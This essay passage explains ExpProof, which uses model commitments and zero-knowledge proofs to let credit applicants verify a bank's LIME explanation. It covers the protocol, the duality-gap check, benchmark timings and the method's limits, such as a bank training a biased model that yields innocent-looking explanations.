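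The larger problem is that such checks are slow and rare. The Court of Justice answered more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long. A bank that expects only one in many thousands of refused applicants to sue may not worry much about what a court would find.

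### Sealing the model and proving a calculation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) builds on the argument by Bordt and colleagues and proposes a check that every applicant could run on her own computer. The check is meant to stop a provider from explaining a different model from the one that made the decision, and from running the explanation method incorrectly. The bank that retrained its model in March but kept explaining February's version would fail the check.

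ExpProof relies on two tools from cryptography. The first is a commitment, which fixes the bank's model without revealing it. The bank puts the model's weights through a public procedure and publishes the short code that comes out. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the bank can't later find different weights that produce the same code.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man doubts that two balls, one red and one green, differ. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and either swaps the balls or doesn't. His friend then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and the chance of 20 right guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers he can be confident that the balls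 differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

The bank would prove that it holds weights that match the published code and that LIME, run on those weights, gives the explanation in the letter. The proof is a small file, so the applicant doesn't have to ask a series of questions. The bank has only a negligible chance of producing a file that passes for a false statement, and she learns nothing about the weights from the file beyond what the decision and the explanation already reveal.

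### Proving a LIME explanation

The protocol has a setup stage, which the bank completes once, and a stage that it repeats for every applicant:

1. The bank commits to the model's weights and to a secret random number. It makes the model's general design public, and either publishes or commits to LIME's settings.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own.
3. A public formula adds the two random numbers and uses the sum to generate LIME's artificial applicants.
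4. The bank runs the committed model on the artificial applicants and fits LIME's linear model to the answers.
5. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out these steps correctly.
6. Her computer checks the proof against the published code.

LIME's scores depend partly on which artificial applicants it draws, so a bank that controlled the draw could rerun LIME until it liked the result. With the shared random number, neither the bank nor the real applicant can steer the outcome, because the bank has to fix its number before it sees hers, and she never learns the bank's number.

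Proving a calculation in this way takes far more computing than doing it, so ExpProof avoids steps that the proof software handles badly. The software works only with whole numbers and has no exponential function, which LIME needs for its weights, so ExpProof looks up the function's values in a table.

Fitting the linear model would be especially expensive, because it involves a search for the best coefficients. ExpProof lets the bank do the search in private and proves only that the result is good enough. In this version of LIME, the best coefficients w are those that minimise

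l(w) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z)² + ‖w‖₁,

where π(z) is the weight of artificial applicant z, f(z) is the model's answer, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, which discourages using many features. Every problem of this type has a companion, called its dual, whose value g can never be higher than the lowest possible l. If the bank supplies coefficients w and any valid value g, then

l(w) − (lowest possible l) ≤ l(w) − g.

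The right-hand side is the duality gap. If it is small, the bank's coefficients must be nearly the best, and a verifier can confirm this without knowing the best ones.

A problem with one artificial applicant and one feature shows how this works. If the model's answer is 2, the feature's value is 1 and the weight is 1, the loss is l(w) = (2 − w)² + |w| and the dual is g(u) = 2u − u²/4, for u from −1 to 1. Setting u to 1 gives g = 1.75, so no coefficient can have a loss below 1.75. If the bank reports w = 1.4, the loss is 1.76 and the gap is only 0.01. If it reports w = 0.5 to make the feature look less important, the loss is 2.75 and the gap of 1 exposes the error.

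A small gap guarantees that the loss is nearly minimal, but very different coefficients can sometimes have the same loss. If the bank records both monthly and annual salary and puts them on the same scale, LIME can put all the weight on either figure or split it between them, with an equally good fit. The bank could then choose which salary figure to name and still produce a valid proof.

### Tests on small networks

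Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets with 14 to 23 features each: US census records, German Credit and a larger set on credit card default. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, so even with 23 features they had only about 700 weights. They also tested random forests of five or six decision trees. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, so that the proof software could handle them, reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

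With 300 artificial applicants per explanation, the networks gave these results:

| | Standard LIME, highest figure | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | About 1.5 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check the proof | About 0.12 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 13 KB | 18.3 KB |

The applicant has very little work to do. The bank needs more computing power. The team used a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, though it made no special effort to run the work in parallel. At 1.5 minutes per explanation, one such server could prove 960 explanations a day, so a lender with 10,000 refusals a day would need 11 servers, which a large bank could afford.

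BorderLIME, the slower variant, is for applicants the model refuses by a wide margin. The model may also refuse all the artificial applicants near such a person, which leaves LIME no change in the decision to explain. BorderLIME searches outwards in several directions for the nearest point where the decision changes and runs LIME there. Its explanations matched the model's nearby decisions as well as standard LIME's did, and sometimes better. However, they describe the model around a different person from the one who received the letter.

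The team also tried leaving out the weights π(z), which reduces the computation the proof needs. The explanations matched the model about as well without them. This is unsurprising at the settings used. The artificial applicants are so close to the real one that a typical weight is about 0.93, and treating them all equally changes little. The result might not hold for wider neighbourhoods.

### What a valid proof leaves open

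A valid proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the model it committed to, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful to the model. If the kernel width is a poor choice, the explanation will be poor and the proof will still be valid. Yadav and colleagues accept this, and describe their system as providing one of three things that a trustworthy explanation needs. The other two are that the explanation is faithful and stable, and that it withstands deliberate manipulation.

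ExpProof gives an example of manipulation that its own proofs can't catch. A bank could train its model to make biased decisions and produce innocent-looking LIME explanations. Everything the bank later proved about that model would be true. Preventing this would require the bank to prove how it trained the model as well. Other researchers have built proofs of training, but ExpProof doesn't include one.

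Bordt and colleagues identify four choices, which a commitment stops the bank from making again for each applicant, so it can no longer pick the kernel width that best hides the reason for one refusal. It can still choose a model and settings that suit its interests overall before it commits. A regulator could narrow that choice by prescribing the method and its settings, much as Hinns and colleagues recommend for counterfactuals.

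The commitment protects applicants only if they all see the same one. If the bank sent each applicant a separate code, it could use a different model for each and every proof would still pass. The bank therefore has to publish the code, with the date. This would also help courts, because an expert who receives a model years after a refusal could check it against the code published at the time. Without that code, the expert has no easy way to know whether it is the model the bank used.

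Public commitments might have prevented the contradiction in CK's case, where the firm told her one thing about her credit and the phone company acted on another. If she and the phone company had each received a score with a proof tied to the same code and the same data about her, the scores would have had to match.

### Larger models, SHAP and a more direct proof

ExpProof's networks are tiny compared with many models in use. Much larger models' outputs can be proved, and Yadav and colleagues cite a 2023 project that did this for a network with 512 layers. But LIME needs the model's output on hundreds of artificial applicants, so proving an explanation takes far more work than proving a decision.

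KernelSHAP would need even more computation. With 1,024 subsets and 100 background rows, the settings that Hwang and colleagues used, it queries the model 102,400 times, about 340 times as often as LIME did in these tests. If proof time grew in proportion, 1.5 minutes would become more than eight hours. The actual time would depend on how much of the 1.5 minutes is spent on the model's answers and how much is fixed overhead. The bank would also have to commit to its background data, because otherwise it could choose a different comparison group for each applicant.

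Other teams have used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a secret model is accurate or fair, without explaining its decisions. Such a proof may be more useful than a certified LIME score to an applicant who suspects discrimination. The bank could run its committed model on her application again, with only her nationality changed, and prove both results. This takes two model outputs instead of 300, and it would compare her with an otherwise identical citizen, which no letter does. The test would not detect a model that infers nationality from her postcode, because the postcode would be the same in both runs.
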